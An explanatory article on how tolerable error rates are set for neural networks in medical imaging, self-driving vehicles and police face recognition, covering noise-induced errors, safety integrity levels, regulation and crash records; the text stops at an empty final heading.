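# Reliability requirements for deep learning in medicine, self-driving vehicles and policing, and the errors that noise causes

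## Reliability, noise and the errors that noise causes

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples. Engineers take a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, and give it many images with the right answer for each. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers until the outputs mostly match the answers. Hospitals use these networks to look for disease in scans, vehicle makers use them to find pedestrians and road signs in camera images, and police forces use them to compare faces with a watchlist. A reliability requirement limits how often a network may be wrong. Any of these networks will sometimes be wrong, and poor images make errors more frequent.

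Reliability is the probability, per decision, per hour or per mile, that a system does what its users require under stated conditions. A failure is an occasion when it does not. An error is a wrong output from the network, and many errors never become failures because a doctor overrules the output or the next video frame corrects it. The stated conditions matter because the same pedestrian detector can be far less reliable in fog at night than on a dry afternoon.

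### False positives, false negatives and the threshold

A detection network can report something that is absent (a false positive) or miss something that is present (a false negative). The invented counts below are for 1,000 scans, 100 of which show disease.

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Network flags the scan | 90 | 45 (false positives) |
| Network clears the scan | 10 (false negatives) | 855 |

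Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the network flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears, here 855 of 900, or 95%. People who test face recognition usually quote the false alert rate instead, which is the share of people not on the watchlist whom the system wrongly flags. This rate is 100% minus the specificity, so with these counts it would be 5%, which is far too high for a camera in a railway station.

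None of these figures gives the chance that a particular flag is right, which in the table is 90 out of 135, or two in three. If only one scan in a hundred showed disease, the same network would produce 90 correct flags for every 495 wrong ones. Accuracy is no better a guide, since the network in the table gets 94.5% of scans right and a program that labelled every scan healthy would get 90%.

Most networks produce a score, and the system reports a finding when the score exceeds a decision threshold. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms, so the best setting depends on which error does more harm. A missed tumour can be fatal, while a false alarm leads to another test. A car that brakes hard for a shadow may cause a rear-end collision, but that is usually less harmful than failing to brake for a child. In policing, false positives are the more serious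 concern because they can put innocent people in jail.

### What makes a use safety-critical

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines a system as safety-critical if its failure can harm users, the public or the environment. Harm means injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines how often the harm occurs with how severe it is, and tolerable risk is the level that society accepts in a given context. For example, the same aircraft has different tolerable risks in passenger and military service. The report considers a system safe when its risk is below the tolerable level, so that level must be specified before a system can be called safe.

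The committee's examples include diagnostic imaging and collision avoidance, but not police identification. A wrongful arrest fits the definition badly because it takes away a person's liberty without necessarily injuring anyone or damaging anything. It still belongs in the same class because the harm is serious and hard to undo. Losing a large sum of money counts as damage to property.

### Kinds of noise

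Noise is any unwanted change to the input between the scene and the network. Some of it arises before the light reaches the sensor. Low light, rain, fog, snow, smoke and dust all make a camera image ambiguous, as the National Academies point out, and distant objects are affected most. Low sun glaring into a car's front camera is another common source. Other noise arises in the sensor. A CT scan, which builds a picture from X-rays, is grainy at a low dose because few X-rays reach the detector, and it blurs if the patient moves. Noise can also enter after the image is captured. A street camera compresses its video to save storage, and the compression smears the fine detail of a face that was already small in the frame.

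Researchers call naturally occurring kinds of noise corruptions, and often simulate them at graded severities. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, applied ten corruptions to a thousand photographs. The corruptions included three kinds of blur, random grain, stray black and white pixels, darkening, brightening, and blocked patches. The kind of noise mattered as well as the amount. All five networks tested lost more accuracy to many small blocked patches, a rough stand-in for snow, than to one large patch that hid the same area.

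Hardware faults and mislabelled training data also cause errors, but neither counts as noise because neither alters the input on its way to the network. Changes of setting partly overlap with noise. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) lists changing weather and camera set-ups in cars, and different imaging protocols and anatomy in medicine, among the reasons a network receives inputs unlike its training examples. Of these, weather counts as noise, but unfamiliar anatomy does not, since a scan of an unusual patient can be clean.

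An adversarial perturbation is a small change made deliberately to cause a network to err. The National Academies reproduce a well-known type of example, in which a change too faint for the eye to see makes AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, label a school bus as an ostrich. Anyone who sets a failure rate should treat such attacks separately from noise. An engineer can measure how often fog occurs and use that frequency to calculate a failure rate. Attacks have no comparable frequency, and an attacker can keep trying until something works. Lohn observes that snow will not change the way it falls to interfere with a network. Lohn also points out that people do not call cars brittle, even though anyone who knows cars can drain the brake fluid from one. The law provides part of the protection against sabotage.

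### The simplest model of a noise-induced error

A noise-induced error is a wrong output on a noisy input that the network would have got right without the noise. An image corresponds to a point in a space with one coordinate for each pixel value. The network divides that space into regions, one for each possible answer, and the surface between two regions is the decision boundary. In the simplest model, this boundary is flat (linear) and a single clean input lies at distance d from it, on the correct side. Noise adds an independent random amount to each coordinate, drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation s.

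Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the input across. Movement parallel to the boundary changes nothing. With noise of this sort, the part along any single direction is itself Gaussian with standard deviation s. The input therefore crosses when one Gaussian number exceeds d, and the probability of that is

Φ(−d/s),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

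At d = 3s the error probability is 0.13%. If the noise doubles, the input lies only 1.5 standard deviations from the boundary and the probability rises to 6.7%, about fifty times as high. If the noise halves, the probability falls to roughly one in a billion. Because the error probability rises so steeply with noise, a good result on clean images is a poor guide to performance in fog.

Real inputs lie at various distances from the decision boundary, and the nearest ones account for most of the average error rate. If 99 images in every 100 lie at 6s and one lies at 1.5s, the overall error rate is 0.067%, almost all of it from the image at 1.5s. In *FANNet*, Naseer, Minhas and colleagues (2019) found a similar unevenness in a small network that tells two types of leukaemia apart from measurements of five genes. They searched for harmful changes to the inputs, in whole percentages. No change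 of 11% or less made a correct answer wrong. Above that, a few samples close to the boundary changed label easily, while others kept theirs under changes of 50%. The test set held only 34 samples, so the 11% figure applies only to them and cannot be used as a safety margin for new patients.

The model's assumption that a noisy image still contains the right answer is questionable. If fog is thick enough to hide a pedestrian completely, the information is missing from the image, and a better-placed decision boundary could not recover it.

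### Why a tiny chosen change does what a large random one rarely does

The same model explains why adversarial perturbations can be so small. An image with n pixel values is a point in n dimensions, and noise with standard deviation s on each value has a total length of about s√n. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, work through an example with the small colour pictures of the CIFAR-10 benchmark, which have 3,072 values each. If s = 0.1 and a linear classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies of a picture, solving the formula for the distance to the boundary gives d = −sΦ⁻¹(0.01), or about 0.23. The noise typically has a length of 5.54. A change aimed at the boundary can therefore reach it with less than one-twentieth the length of random noise that causes an error only 1% of the time.

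Random noise causes fewer errors than an attack of the same size because it is spread over all n dimensions of the input, so only about 1/√n of its length points towards the boundary between labels. An attacker can put the whole change in that direction. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, when the boundary curves only slightly, the random noise needed to change a label is of the order of √n times as long as the smallest change that can do so. For pictures from ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, √n is about 400.

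Their experiments tested noise that is mostly random but slightly aimed. They picked a random set of m directions, searched within it for the shortest harmful change, and compared its length with a prediction of √(n/m) times the smallest harmful change overall. For four classifiers, the measured length averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction, even with m at a hundredth of n. These results strongly support the geometry, but the support is less direct for purely random noise, where it rests on the theorem and on plots in which the boundaries look nearly flat. With m at a hundredth of n, a change only ten times as long as the smallest harmful one is enough to cause an error, so slightly aimed noise remains dangerous.

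Natural noise is seldom random in every direction. Fog lightens whole regions, and blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, extended the analysis to Gaussian noise with such correlations, and also to stray-pixel noise and the rounding of pixel values. For a typical boundary, correlated random noise must still be about √n times as large as the smallest harmful change to cause an error. This factor shrinks when the noise concentrates in the directions to which the network is most sensitive. In the extreme case, their formula gives a factor of about one, which means that the noise does as much harm as an attack of the same size. How close real fog or compression comes to that extreme for a given network has to be measured, because the theory does not predict it.

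Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how accurate the flat model is for them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network erred 1% of the time, then used an attack algorithm to find the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the flat model's prediction. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle, under noise of typical length 31.4. The flat model predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. But a search that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance for a poodle error. The formula therefore gives a rough sense of scale but does not guarantee that there are no closer errors.

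They also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for boundaries of any shape. If a network errs on a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −sΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit. A designer who wants noisy images to be hard to attack must therefore first make the error rate under noise very low.

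Ordinary and adversarial errors can still look different to a person. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used a controlled visual task with plentiful training data. They found that ordinary errors cluster near the true dividing line between classes, on images that people also find hard, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often blatant. Restricting the attack to changes that kept the image within the range of natural ones for the task removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and training the network on images with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. Ford and colleagues also found that training with noise increased both the noise level a network could withstand and the distance from an input to the nearest error.

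### Safety integrity levels

Engineers had numbers for tolerable failure long before deep learning. The standard IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic safety systems in any industry and sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a function that acts rarely, such as an emergency shutdown, it limits the probability of failure per demand, a demand being an occasion when the function has to act. For one that acts often or all the time, it limits failures per hour. Edition 2 is the current text, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for Edition 3. The limits, in the approximate form in which Lohn gives them, are these:

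| Level | Failures per demand, at most | Failures per hour, at most |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ (1 in 10) | 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000 hours) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) | 10⁻⁸ (1 in 100 million hours) |

Each figure is the upper limit of a range, and the lower limit is a tenth of that figure. The National Academies suggest traffic lights at an intersection as a possible example of SIL 1, and an aircraft's electronic flight controls as an example of SIL 4.

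Lohn compared these limits with benchmark results from 2020. The best ImageNet classifiers had accuracies in the upper 80s, in percent, when only their first guess counted, and in the upper 90s when any of their first five guesses could be correct. Accuracy in detecting disease from medical images was comparable. Lohn placed these error rates, all above 1%, at the lowest level of the per-demand scale, SIL 1, but the first-guess error rates were above 10%, which is too high even for that level.

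The gap is much wider when failures are counted per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. To get fewer than one image wrong in a thousand hours, which corresponds to the least strict limit in civil aviation, the network would need an accuracy of 0.99999997. SIL 1 allows a hundredth as many failures, or about three errors in ten billion images.

Converting an error rate per image into a failure rate per hour requires the number of images per hour and the share of errors that lead to harm. The number of images alone can change whether an error rate is acceptable. At an error rate of 0.1%, a hospital network that reads 50 scans a day makes about one error every twenty days, while a street camera that scans 3,000 passers-by an hour wrongly flags three people every hour. The share of errors that do harm is harder to estimate, and Lohn's calculation in effect sets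 it at 100%. A car films the same pedestrian in dozens of successive frames, so missing the pedestrian in one frame seldom matters, but fog degrades all the frames at once.

Newer figures show about the same gap. In 2025 the National Academies still described a 5% error rate on ImageNet as excellent, and contrasted it with failure rates below 10⁻⁹ for critical subsystems. The footnote to the passage cites the 2012 AlexNet paper, so the 5% is not a new measurement. The National Academies give no unit for the 10⁻⁹, but in Lohn's table of standards that value appears only as the hourly limit for the highest aviation level. They also report that accuracy on deliberately attacked images in RobustBench, a public benchmark, had not risen much above 70%.

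The comparison is imperfect because ImageNet involves choosing one label out of a thousand, a different task from spotting a pedestrian or matching a face. Lohn concedes that one error in a million may be an unfair goal for it. The US military's system safety standard and DO-178C, the aviation software standard, also set no numerical reliability target for software, on the grounds that engineers cannot estimate software failure the way they estimate hardware wear.

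A safety integrity level also applies to a whole function, which can be more reliable than its parts. In the car industry's version of the scheme, which runs from A to D, two independent components at level B can together satisfy level D, the strictest. In principle, a network that misses one object in twenty could still be part of a very safe car if a radar or a second camera caught what it missed. This requires the components to fail independently, but fog can make two cameras fail at the same time.

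## Setting the tolerable failure rate for self-driving vehicles

Almost every rule for self-driving vehicles sets the tolerable failure rate by comparison with human drivers. The rules differ on which drivers to compare with, and on whether reducing total harm is enough if some road users end up worse off. Few specify a numerical rate, so the manufacturer usually has to choose one and defend it.

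### Which human driver?

Self-driving vehicles are easiest to compare with the average driver, because governments count road deaths. *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. This is about one death every 91 million miles. The average includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers, so a vehicle could match it and still drive worse than most sober people.

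British law uses a stricter comparison, with a "careful and competent" driver. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that this is already the legal benchmark for human drivers. The standard has no agreed definition in terms of crashes, and so no death rate, but an invented example gives a sense of scale. If careless and impaired drivers covered a tenth of the miles and caused half the deaths, everyone else would have a rate of about 0.61 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over half the US average.

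A third standard is a positive balance of risk, meaning that the vehicles must reduce total harm on the roads. The phrase comes from a German government ethics commission, which in 2017 made such a reduction a condition for licensing automated vehicles. A low rate of harm per mile does not guarantee a reduction in the total. If robotaxis were 20% safer per mile than the cars they replaced but led people to travel 30% further, total harm would rise by 4%. It would also rise if robotaxis drew passengers away from buses that were even safer.

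Regulators also use the term "absence of unreasonable risk", which they often define by comparison with human driving. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines a risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service and situation. Under this definition, a driverless shuttle bus has to be at least as safe as buses with drivers, which is harder than matching private cars.

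*Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's consultation on draft safety principles, describes Britain's disagreement over how safe self-driving vehicles should be. The official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland considered three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers, but they disagreed about how much safer. When an earlier government proposed the competent and careful standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

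Some of the opponents thought that machines that never get tired or drunk should drive better than a careful person. The department answers that nobody has defined a measurable standard above "careful and competent", and that a higher bar would delay vehicles that could already save lives. The National Academies say more generally that setting the tolerable risk too high reduces safety and setting it too low holds back innovation. The department's argument about delay depends on evidence that the vehicles really are safer, which it takes mostly from one American company.

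### From deaths per mile to failures per hour

Engineers usually state limits per hour, so a rate per mile needs converting. Multiplying it by the speed gives deaths per hour:

1.10 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile × 30 miles per hour = 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

That is one death in about three million hours of driving. The table applies the same conversion to other figures. The 2024 rate comes from NHTSA's annual count of 39,254 deaths, and the early 2026 rate is a projection from a later issue of NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026). The European figure is converted in the opposite direction because the Commission states it per hour.

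| Benchmark | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths per hour at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| US roads, 2024 | 1.19 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| US roads, 2025 (estimate) | 1.10 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| US roads, first quarter of 2026 (projection) | 0.99 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| European Commission's indicative limit | 0.33 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

On the IEC 61508 scale, the US rates fall within SIL 2, which runs from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. The European figure is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Doubling the assumed speed to 60 mph would double the US hourly rates but still leave them in SIL 2.

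The comparison is loose, however, because the scale measures dangerous failures of a safety function and the table measures deaths. Most driving errors kill nobody, so a vehicle could fail more often than once in three million hours and still match the human death rate. The US average also covers motorways, country roads and city streets, while most robotaxis work in cities. A fair benchmark would compare robotaxis with human drivers on the same streets at the same times of day.

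A low failure rate can still mean many deaths in a large fleet. Robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to an International Energy Agency report cited in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. If each vehicle drove ten hours a day at 30 mph and caused as many deaths per mile as US drivers do, about ten people a year would die. The agency expects between 700,000 and three million robotaxis by 2035, which on the same assumptions would cause roughly 840 to 3,600 deaths a year, although human drivers covering the same distance would cause just as many.

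### Britain: behaviour instead of a number

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary must publish a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and road safety in Great Britain better with them than without them. The Act therefore combines the careful-driver standard with a positive balance of risk. Parliament passed it in May 2024, but the section containing this test was not in force then, and ministers cannot use it to authorise vehicles until both Houses approve the statement. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The insurance brokers' association, BIBA (2026), expects the government to put the final version before Parliament in 2027.

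The draft contains ten principles but no target rate. Respondents had suggested one, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but the Department for Transport gives several reasons for leaving it out. Trials in Britain are too small to show statistically whether a vehicle meets a target. Collision rates differ between types of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions. Crash statistics also accumulate only once the vehicles are on the road, which is too late to inform the decision to authorise them.

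These are good reasons not to make authorisation depend on a crash rate, but they apply less well after authorisation. The Act also requires the government to assess the performance of the whole fleet every year. The draft sets no numerical ceiling for that assessment, although the government could use one once the fleet is large enough.

Instead, the department proposes to judge each vehicle by its behaviour: how well it stays under control, anticipates hazards, obeys traffic rules, interacts with other road users, and adapts to road and weather conditions. It argues that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping, and defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

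Good behaviour in a driving test is weaker evidence of safety for an automated vehicle than for a person. An examiner can assume that someone who spots a cyclist in sunshine will almost certainly recognise one in drizzle, but cannot assume this of a neural network. The department accepts that automated vehicles may introduce different risks from human drivers. A behavioural test would have to repeat the same manoeuvres under many kinds of noise to provide much evidence about the vehicle's failure rate.

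### Europe: an indicative number and tests with a formula

The European Commission comes closest to setting a numerical failure rate. A footnote to its 2022 regulation gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as a possible limit for vehicles entering the market, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The figure is not binding. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, the performance of carefully driven vehicles and the state of the art. It may use another measure if it can show that this leaves no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer remains responsible for a vehicle's safety after the authorities approve it.

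The regulation also contains requirements that testers can check on a track. For example, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian until late, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact.

The requirement for road users who cut into the vehicle's lane is more precise. The system has to avoid a collision if the time left before impact is at least

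v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2,

a formula that reproduces the limits in the regulation's table. Here v is the speed at which the vehicle is closing on the other road user, β the strongest braking (6 m/s² for a car with belted passengers), ρ the delay before braking starts (0.1 seconds) and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 seconds). At a closing speed of 60 km/h this gives 1.64 seconds, or about 27 metres. The requirement applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A camera taking ten images a second would give the network about eight images of a cyclist before braking had to begin.

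These limits apply regardless of environmental conditions, which would seem to include fog, though a cyclist hidden by fog may not count as visible. A manufacturer can also exclude fog from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to work. The system must then detect fog and bring the vehicle to a safe stop. A manufacturer can therefore meet the rule with a network that performs badly in fog, provided the vehicle reliably detects fog.

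Passing such a test also provides little evidence about rare failures. A system that misses one pedestrian in a thousand will nearly always pass ten trials. So far, the European Commission has limited the consequences of a mistaken approval partly by limiting the number of vehicles. The scheme that has let driverless vehicles onto the market since 2022 applies only to types with no more than 1,500 registrations a year in the EU (European Commission, 2026).

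### The UN regulation and the United States

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards voted for rules that *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Most of the legal process was still to come, although news reports described the rules as adopted. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) sent the draft, numbered 185, to the countries in its 1958 vehicle agreement. It becomes a UN regulation unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it will remain a draft until the end of January 2027.

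The draft requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers would have to show this with a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, backed by evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". Manufacturers would also need an audited safety management system and would have to monitor their vehicles in service.

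There is still no settled way for a manufacturer to show that its vehicles match a careful driver. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance on this, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Manufacturers would explain how they had applied the standard, using either a model of a reference driver or a list of behaviours. Two companies could then meet the same requirement with quite different evidence, so a buyer could not compare their failure rates.

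The United States voted for the same text under a separate 1998 agreement. According to CTV News, the main difference is that vehicles approved in one country of the 1958 agreement can be sold in the others without further checks, while the 1998 agreement has no such mutual recognition. The vote obliges the US government to consider the rules but does not make them US law.

In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal official approves the design before sale. After sale, NHTSA investigates defects and seeks recalls when a defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Some states, including California, also require permits for driverless services. The practical limit on failures is therefore the point at which NHTSA demands a recall or a state withdraws a permit, and manufacturers can't look up a number for either in advance.

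### What the engineering standards demand

Manufacturers also follow technical standards, which contain failure rates but none for a neural network's errors.

ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a memory chip that corrupts data. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation in which it could occur arises and how easily a driver could control it, and the rating determines the integrity level. For level D, the standard gives a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour. That target does not cover a network that misses a pedestrian while every component works as designed.

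ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise without any fault because the system meets a situation beyond its abilities. The EU regulation also separates these hazards from malfunctions, listing missed detections, fog, rain, shadows and sunlight under "operational safety". Most errors caused by noise are of this kind. ISO 21448 requires the developer to search for conditions that trigger such errors, choose its own criterion for acceptable risk, and gather evidence that the vehicle meets it.

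ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this approach to the AI components of a vehicle. Developers must derive safety requirements for the network from those for the vehicle, show that the training and test data suit the intended conditions, and keep checking after release. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists the topics it must cover. Neither document sets a minimum accuracy. A manufacturer could comply with all four standards and still choose an error rate that a regulator would reject.

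One reason for the omission is that the same error rate can be harmless in one vehicle and lethal in another. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that developers should not yet be held to a fixed method for deriving such requirements. They suggest starting from a principle already used in safety regulation, that a new system should be "globally at least equivalent" to the one it replaces or to human performance. The resulting limit is then divided among the components. "Globally" means that only the total risk counts, so a rise in one kind of risk can be offset by a fall in another.

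### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published the best-known comparison between driverless vehicles and human drivers. Its own researchers carried out the peer-reviewed study, which covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human behind the wheel, up to January 2025. The Department for Transport cites the results.

| Type of crash | Reduction against human drivers |
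|---|---|
| Serious injury | 85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 82% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% |

A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Claims are a useful check because the other people in a crash have a financial reason to report it. But the study was not fully independent, because it used data supplied by Waymo.

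The department quotes the percentages without intervals, and for rare events the intervals are wide. Suppose a fleet had two serious crashes where human drivers would have had thirteen. That is a reduction of 85%, but the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 98%. Such a result would be strong evidence that the fleet was safer than the benchmark, but it wouldn't show precisely how much safer. For deaths, it would be hard to tell whether the fleet was safer at all. At the US average, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so a fleet with no deaths over that distance could simply have been lucky.

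The choice of drivers for comparison matters as much as the number of crashes. The department treats Waymo's figures as a comparison with the average driver, but its draft principles would require a comparison with sober, attentive, law-abiding drivers in similar places and circumstances. In the invented example above, careful drivers had 56% of the average death rate. If the same ratio held for serious injuries, Waymo's 85% reduction would shrink to about 73% relative to careful drivers. That would still be a large improvement, so the main conclusion does not depend on including drunk drivers in the comparison.

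The department's other reservation is that the findings come from one operator and may not hold for other companies or for Britain. Weather is part of the problem, because Waymo drove most of those miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, where there is some fog and almost no snow. A low crash rate there is good evidence of safety in those cities but poor evidence of safety in a Scottish winter.

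### What a good average can hide

A self-driving vehicle can have a low average crash rate and still be dangerous in particular conditions. Suppose human drivers have one crash per million miles in clear weather and two in fog, and that 5% of miles are foggy, so that they average 1.05. A driverless fleet with 0.3 crashes per million miles in clear weather and 6 in fog would crash three times as often as human drivers in fog, yet its overall average would be 0.585, which is 44% lower than theirs.

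A fleet could also protect its passengers so well that its total safety record improved while cyclists fared worse. The European definition of unreasonable risk might allow this, because it refers to the overall level of risk for occupants and other road users. The British draft is stricter, since vehicles must avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This wording allows some increase, but the draft does not define how much. Waymo's figures are limited evidence against this concern, because injuries fell among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

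But those categories are broad, and a dangerous behavior can exist for a long time without affecting them. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles to correct software that could let them drive past a school bus stopped with its red lights flashing. US drivers must stop in that situation because children may be crossing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported about twenty such incidents, some after Waymo's first change to the software.

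The incidents in Austin injured nobody, so they added nothing to the crash statistics. A comparison of injury rates could have continued to show an improvement for years, until a vehicle hit a child. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, and the recall does not show that Waymo's vehicles did so more often. But a software flaw can affect every vehicle in the fleet, unlike one driver's bad habit. Sharing software also makes the flaw easier to correct, provided the first correction works.

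An average rate therefore needs separate limits for particular conditions and groups of people, along with a count of dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. This makes proof harder because each condition or group has fewer miles and crashes than the whole, so the uncertainty intervals are wider where the average is least informative.

### What one failure can cost

For an operator, the tolerable rate may be far lower than the law requires, because a single failure can threaten the business. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but struck her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Pulling over is reasonable after most collisions, but the system had not recognised that a person was under the car.

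California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. The crash was only partly responsible for that loss. Cruise's failure to give regulators a full account of the dragging did much of the damage to its position, and General Motors also cited competition and the cost of expanding the service.

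Losses this large give an operator a strong reason to prevent failures, but also a reason to disclose as little as possible about those that happen. The European regulation makes it harder to withhold information by requiring vehicles to record every detected collision, system failure and emergency stop. The UN draft would likewise require manufacturers to keep safety-relevant data and monitor performance continuously.

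## Setting the tolerable error rate for medical systems

An error rate that is acceptable in one medical test can be dangerous in another, so medicine has no equivalent of deaths per 100 million miles. A network that misses 13% of early eye disease may be good enough if the disease takes years to progress and the patient has another test in twelve months. Missing 13% of strokes is much harder to defend, because treatment has to start within hours. Regulators therefore weigh benefit against risk separately for each use.

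### Benefit and risk

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It requires manufacturers to list the ways a device could cause harm, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and compare the results with limits they set themselves, since the standard doesn't specify any.

The EU's 2017 medical device regulation sets no general limit on error rates either. It requires risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient, taking account of the state of the art. An error rate that was acceptable when no alternative existed may therefore become unacceptable once a better test is on sale. The EU's AI Act also requires robustness but doesn't set a numerical threshold for it.

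The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for different evidence depending on a device's route to market. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that 78% of the AI-enabled devices on the US market are in radiology. Most devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that a product is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one. The De Novo route, for new kinds of device, requires independent evidence of safety and effectiveness. Under 510(k), the tolerable error rate is in effect close to that of the earlier device, which may have had little clinical testing.

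The FDA has not finished its main guidance on AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which recommends what manufacturers should submit and how they should manage a device after release. The guidance was still a draft in July 2026, and an FDA planning list put the final version on its B-list, the lower of two priority levels. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October 2026 that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

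The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how a manufacturer can get advance approval for specified changes to a network. The plan includes a numerical performance level that each updated version must reach, but that number applies only to the device in question. The FDA sets no minimum accuracy for medical networks in general.

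### From the cost of errors to a threshold

A hospital can work out when to act on a network's output by comparing the harm from the two kinds of error. Suppose a network gives a woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, a probability p of showing cancer. Let C_fn be the harm from missing a cancer and C_fp the harm from recalling a healthy woman for more tests. Recalling her carries an expected harm of (1 − p)C_fp, and sending her home carries an expected harm of pC_fn. Recall is the better choice when the second is larger, which happens when

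p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

If a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a needless recall, the threshold for recall is a cancer probability of 1/51, or about 2%. At exactly that probability, the hospital recalls 50 healthy women for each woman with cancer. Most recalled women will have a higher probability, because the threshold is the lowest probability that leads to a recall.

The ratio of 50 is a value judgement, and the threshold depends heavily on it. A ratio of 10 gives a threshold of 9%, and a ratio of 200 gives 0.5%. A patient may think mainly of the cancer, while a health service also has to count the biopsies and the appointments that needless recalls take from other people. Test data cannot settle that disagreement, so whoever chooses the threshold should state the ratio.

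The formula also assumes that the network's probabilities are accurate. If 5% of the scans that it scores at just under 2% really show cancer, the hospital will send home women whom it meant to recall. Noise in the scans is one possible cause of this mismatch.

A well-chosen threshold gets the best out of a network, but the network may still be too inaccurate to use. To judge that, the hospital can add up the expected harm per patient:

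π(1 − sensitivity)C_fn + (1 − π)(1 − specificity)C_fp,

where π is the prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. If this total is lower than the total for current practice, the network's errors are tolerable by this measure. The comparison leaves out some harms, such as treatment for a cancer that would never have caused symptoms.

### How prevalence changes the result

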